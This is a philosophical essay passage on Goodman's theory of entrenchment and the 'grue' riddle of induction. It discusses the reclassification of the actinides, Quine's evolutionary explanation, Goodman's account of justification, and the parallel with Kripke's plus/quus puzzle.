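### When a new classification conflicts with an old one

Many new predicates don't need to gain entrenchment from old ones, because poor entrenchment counts against a hypothesis only when it conflicts with a much better entrenched one. When Marie and Pierre Curie introduced the word "radioactive" in 1898, people had no established generalizations about which substances gave off such rays, so "All uranium compounds are radioactive" didn't conflict with any better entrenched hypothesis. Much scientific vocabulary similarly describes things that earlier words didn't.

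Evidence can remove an older rival hypothesis, since a refuted hypothesis cannot override another. The history of seaborgium's place in the periodic table shows how this works when the new classification is radical.

Until the 1940s, chemists' tables usually put uranium in the same column as tungsten. Elements in a column tend to resemble one another, and chemists had relied on this for decades. By that pattern, the element after uranium should have resembled rhenium, the element after tungsten. But when physicists made it in 1940 and called it neptunium, it behaved much more like uranium. In 1944 Glenn Seaborg proposed moving uranium and its neighbours out of the columns into a separate series, the actinides, related to the rare earths. Seaborgium, later named after him, now occupies the place below tungsten.

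Before 1940, Goodman's rule would have favoured the old classification by columns. "Actinide" had no comparable record, and a parent predicate such as "series of elements" would not have given it enough entrenchment to compete. But neptunium violated the prediction based on the columns, and after that their record no longer counted against the new classification on that point. The rule favoured the old classification only as long as it fitted what chemists had observed, so the rule was not unreasonably cautious.

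The discovery of elements 95 and 96 is harder to reconcile with Goodman's theory. Seaborg's group had failed to find them using methods suited to elements that behave like uranium and plutonium. They succeeded after Seaborg decided to treat the missing elements as chemically similar to the rare earths. He acted on this new classification before it had much of a record, and doing so produced the evidence for it.

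Goodman's rule doesn't forbid this, because it concerns which hypotheses people may adopt, and a chemist can test a hypothesis without adopting it. But a chemist could test countless unentrenched hypotheses, most of them as implausible as the one about grue emeralds. Seaborg's analogy with the rare earths distinguished his hypothesis from the rest, which entrenchment couldn't do because none of them was entrenched. Overhypotheses can capture part of such an analogy by treating the rare earths and the actinides as two series of the same kind, but only for someone who has already thought of grouping the elements that way.

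The objection that the theory shuts out new ideas is therefore too strong, but a weaker objection still holds. When an old and a new classification both fit all the evidence and the old one is much better entrenched, the rule favours the old one even if the new one would explain more. Explanatory power counts only to the extent that it is reflected in inherited entrenchment or a supported overhypothesis, and a radically new classification may have little of either.

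## Does a history of use justify a prediction?

Favouring an old classification over a new one makes sense if there was something right about the old one before people started using it. Goodman said that "green" supports predictions because people have projected it so often. Many readers want to reverse this explanation and say that people have projected "green" so often because it supports predictions.

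### Whether habit or merit came first

If those readers are right, entrenchment through long use might help us recognise projectible predicates, but it isn't what makes them projectible. Similarly, doctors recognise measles by its rash, but the rash isn't what makes the illness measles.

The definition isn't circular, since anyone can count past projections of "green" without asking whether people were right to make them. The dispute is about whether predicates became entrenched because they were right, as Goodman's critics assume, or became right because they were entrenched. In a passage that Dorst quotes, Goodman maintained that our judgements of projectibility derive from our habits of projection, and that the well entrenched predicates "have thereby become the right ones" (p. 98). This matters most for our oldest predicates, because the first people to project a colour had no standards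 to judge it by, whereas a chemist who coins a word today does. Goodman (1984) was blunter in *Notes on the Well-Made World*, where he wrote that why some categories rather than others became entrenched "does not matter here", because entrenchment provides the distinction he needs however it came about.

A judgement can be immediate and still be the product of habit. English speakers hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, and they owe that ability to years of hearing other people talk. This answers a possible objection to Goodman's theory, that nobody consults a record of past use before rejecting "grue". People do reject it as soon as they understand it, and so did Goodman. In a 1947 letter that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, seven years before he published the theory, he said he could usually tell whether a predicate was projectible, though he couldn't define the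 term.

Goodman's rule faces a harder test when the history of use is different. Suppose a community has projected "grue" and "bleen" for centuries, t is still to come, and its gemmologists have examined the same emeralds as ours. The rule then makes "all emeralds are grue" projectible for them and lets it override "all emeralds are green". It therefore makes valid both their prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be blue and our prediction that they will be green.

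Goodman seems to have accepted this. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he called induction with the wrong categories "not merely awkward but wrong", whatever its outcome, and immediately added that the rightness of predicates "may vary with practice". His rule would also let the other community recover. If emeralds examined after t turn out green, "all emeralds are grue" is violated and can't override other hypotheses. The grue-speakers can then start projecting "bleen" for emeralds first examined from t onwards, which means expecting them to be green.

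So the answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the grue-speakers' prediction was worse even before t. Goodman has shown how to do without the assumption that "green" is the better predicate apart from its history of use, but he hasn't shown that the assumption is false.

### Luck and natural selection

Someone who agrees that habit came first may still wonder why predictions about what is green, hard or edible have mostly come true. In *Problems and Projects* Goodman traced our predicates to "chance choices sanctified by habit", which makes their success look like extraordinary luck.

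W. V. Quine, Goodman's colleague at Harvard, offered an evolutionary explanation. People and other animals are born with a sense of which things are alike, and they expect like things to behave alike. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he wrote that so far as this sense fits the regularities of nature, it is presumably a product of natural selection. Animals that grouped things badly would have expected the wrong things and left fewer descendants. He added that the sense changes as a person matures, and that science eventually replaces it with standards of similarity drawn from theory.

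Some endowment of this kind clearly exists. Before the First World War, the zoologist Karl von Frisch fed honeybees on a blue card and found that they later returned to blue cards. Sorting by colour therefore did not begin with human language, and the first people to project a colour word were probably not choosing at random.

Quine's explanation also requires less metaphysics than it may seem to. Hubálek (2025) quotes Quine's statement that "relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds". This view puts Quine fairly close to Goodman, who preferred to speak of "relevant" kinds, partly because "natural" is a poor word for artificial kinds such as musical works. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, points out that facts about nature may well make a class relevant to somebody. On his reading, Goodman denied only that there is anything general to say about this.

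Goodman rejected the evolutionary explanation. According to Dorst, he replied that "green" and "grue" have been equally useful so far. They lead to different predictions only about things first examined after t, so natural selection has had no basis for preferring one to the other.

This is true of any version of "grue" whose date is still ahead, but there are other versions. Dorst, writing in 2014, set his date at the start of 2020. That date has passed, emeralds are still green, and his grue hypothesis is false. Every version with an earlier date has failed in the same way. An ape born expecting ripe fruit to change colour on a particular day would have gone hungry when that day came. Selection could therefore favour animals whose expectations about colour don't depend on the date, without having to compare "green" with a version of "grue" whose date is still ahead. Such animals won't switch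 at a future date either.

A grue-speaker would say that these animals do switch, because at t they stop expecting grue leaves and start expecting bleen ones. But Goodman cannot easily use this against Quine, because biologists state their explanations in well entrenched predicates, and by his own rule we should adopt those explanations when the evidence supports them.

His reply therefore shows that natural selection can't be used to reassure someone who doubts that "green" will go on working, because the account of how selection works already relies on predicates like "green". Selection can still explain why people sorted things by colour long before they had reasons for doing so.

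Goodman also argued that if our minds are built to pick out the projectible predicates, those predicates must share some independent feature for our minds to respond to. That feature would itself define projectibility, and nobody has found one. Dorst considers this Goodman's crucial argument, but it assumes that one explanation must cover every projectible predicate. The way our eyes work may explain why we project "green", and laboratory work may explain why we project "conducts electricity", without the two predicates sharing any such feature.

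### A reason to trust the entrenched predicate

Even if Goodman's rule sorted predictions exactly as careful people do, many philosophers would say that he had described our habits and given no reason to trust them. Goodman holds that bringing rules and practice into agreement is all the justification there is, so in his view these philosophers want something that does not exist.

Goodman borrowed that view from deductive logic, but the parallel is weaker than he first suggested. A valid deduction from true premises always has a true conclusion, which gives us a reason to value deductive rules besides their agreement with our practice. Goodman conceded in *Ways of Worldmaking* that a valid induction may go from true premises to a false conclusion. He thought this difference had inspired "frantic and futile attempts" to prove that good inductions will yield true conclusions at least more often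 than not.

In place of proof, Goodman offered a notion of right categories. A category can be wrong for a purpose, even though it is neither true nor false. His example is a guard who was ordered to shoot any prisoner who moved. The guard immediately shot them all and explained that they were moving rapidly around the sun. He was right about their motion, but his frame of reference was disastrously wrong. For induction, Goodman held, the right categories are the ones we actually use to make inferences, and they come from a tradition that people keep revising.

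To get a fair sample from a barrel of mixed grass seed, we stir the barrel and draw from several levels. Goodman admitted that stirring the barrel, or choosing "green" over "grue", may look like rain-dancing, a ritual whose successes people celebrate and whose failures they dismiss. He answered that the comparison assumes we need an argument that the procedure will improve our chances of being right, a demand he had already rejected. To justify such procedures, he wrote, may be mainly to show "not that they are reliable but that they are authoritative".

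Goodman concedes more here than he needed to. People have danced and had no rain, so the hypothesis "whenever we dance, it rains" is violated, and his rule excludes it however long the tradition. He also said in the same book that good practice rests on habit "in continual revision under frustration and invention". When predictions fail often enough, people change how they predict. We have more reason to rely on a custom that has been open to correction in this way than on one that nobody was willing to give up.

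The correction doesn't help with "grue", though. If people had projected "grue" all along, their predictions would have succeeded exactly as often as ours, provided t is still in the future. Past success therefore gives us a reason to keep using "green" but not to prefer it to "grue". The only difference between them is that people have used "green" and not "grue", and the critics find that difference arbitrary.

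It is hard to see what would satisfy critics who want a justification for relying on entrenchment. The past success of entrenched predicates doesn't establish that they will keep succeeding, because Dorst shows that Goodman's rule has a grue-like rival. A hypothesis is "protoprojectible" if it is projectible before time t and unprojectible afterwards. Everything we know so far fits both "well entrenched hypotheses are projectible" and "well entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible" equally well. Preferring the first because "projectible" is the better entrenched word would assume the rule we are trying to justify. Dorst doesn't think this defeats Goodman's theory, and it shouldn't, because rival theories have the same problem. Even if green is a natural property and grue is not, someone can still ask why the future should follow natural properties.

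Part of the complaint survives, because a critic who gives up all hope of a guarantee can still ask why the fact that a practice is ours should count in its favour. The question hardly arises in chess, where the rules are only what players accept. It does arise for predictions, because an emerald can turn out to be blue whatever our practice is. The word "authoritative" suits the rules of chess, but it leaves out what people care about in a forecast, which is whether it comes true.

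One could also keep Goodman's view of justification and drop the entrenchment rule. If agreement with practice justifies a rule, a rule based on simplicity that sorted predictions as well would be equally justified. The justification also need not depend on rules. *Ways of Worldmaking* discusses judging a whole body of statements by its coherence and the initial credibility of its parts. A scientist who compares two theories this way must still respect accepted practice, but she need not count past projections. This part of Goodman's thought seems more promising than the entrenchment rule, since people do weigh theories against each other and seldom consult the history of a word.

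He kept revising that side of his view. The book suggests that total and permanent acceptability would make a claim right. A note in its fifth printing says that *Reconceptions* (1988), which Goodman wrote with the philosopher Catherine Elgin, replaces the discussion of truth and acceptability with a "drastically different treatment". Dorst lists Elgin among the few philosophers who sympathize with the entrenchment solution. Hilary Putnam's foreword to the 1983 edition of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* likens Goodman's treatment of induction to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, a comparison that turned out to be awkward for the entrenchment solution. According to Kowalenko's *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* (2003), Putnam credited Elgin with suggesting the resemblance.

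### Which class did people entrench?

The comparison became famous through Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a function called quus. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

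She might say that she was following a rule for adding two numbers, which was to count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which means to count as usual unless the heap was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. He can reinterpret any further rule in the same way. Kripke concluded that there seemed to be no fact about what she had meant.

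Dorst finds the same puzzle in the record of past projections, where the uses of "green" fit the grue things as well as the green ones. Perhaps John has been using "green" all his life for the grue things, Matt for the gred things, and Marc for the "grellow" things, which are defined in the same way with yellow. They would have agreed about every leaf and emerald so far. Inferring from this that they mean the same thing assumes that past agreement is a guide to future agreement, but the original question was which regularities to extend. Kripke had already remarked in a footnote that Goodman seemed to take the extensions of "green" and "grue" as known.

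Dorst considers several replies Goodman could make. Early in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman wrote that what we count as a problem depends on where we draw the line between what is already clear and what needs explaining (p. 31). He could put the ordinary use of words on the clear side. Dorst answers that this line would be very tortuous, since the same doubts arise about the classes people use and the classes nature follows, and we should treat the two alike.

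Goodman could instead ask each of us to rely on our own record, since each of us surely knows what we have been calling green. Dorst thinks the same problem arises for an individual's record, because "for two predicates to differ in their histories of use, they must first differ". If Goodman has shown that no feature distinguishes "green" from "grue", nothing could have made it the case that a person was using one rather than the other.

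"Green" and "grue" do differ, since a green emerald that nobody examines before t is green but not grue. Goodman argued that the two predicates mirror each other, so that no definition favours one of them without help from custom. But two things can mirror each other and still have different histories of use, as when a person has worn out the left glove of a pair but not the right. Dorst himself suspects a flaw in the argument that the predicates don't differ, because the same reasoning would show that any two objects share all their features. He wonders whether the difference might be one that nobody can put into words, but this idea, which Goodman would have rejected, is unnecessary because the difference is easy to state.

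The remaining reply is that Goodman may take for granted that words have meanings, since every theory does. Dorst objects that this would be like assuming an answer to scepticism about the external world and then asking what answers it in a special case. Whatever determines that I mean green and not grue already distinguishes the two predicates, so it solves Goodman's problem without any appeal to entrenchment.

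This argument is too hasty. Suppose I mean plus because I am disposed to answer 125. Then someone disposed to answer 5 means quus, and the account distinguishes our meanings but gives no reason to prefer either. Similarly, an account of meaning would establish that we mean green and the grue-speakers mean grue, but not which predicate to project. That was Goodman's question, and entrenchment would still have a role in answering it.

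The difficulty about knowledge is harder to resolve. Kowalenko treats Goodman's and Kripke's puzzles as cases of one problem, how to fit a curve to a finite set of points when many curves pass through all of them. He also notes that many answers to Kripke assume that Goodman's riddle has a solution. Those who appeal to a speaker's dispositions, for example, have to infer them from what the speaker has done so far. So if Goodman relies on one of these answers for an account of meaning, his theory may be circular, because that account may already depend on a solution to his riddle.

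Goodman might not have minded this, since he thought that people always begin with predictions and categories already in hand. But the record of past projections has to be interpreted. To learn from it that "green" is entrenched, a reader has to generalize from the recorded uses to what earlier speakers would have said about stones they never saw. We do this easily with our own predicates. A grue-speaker who read the same documents using her predicates would conclude that "grue" was the entrenched one, and nothing written in them before t would show that she was wrong.
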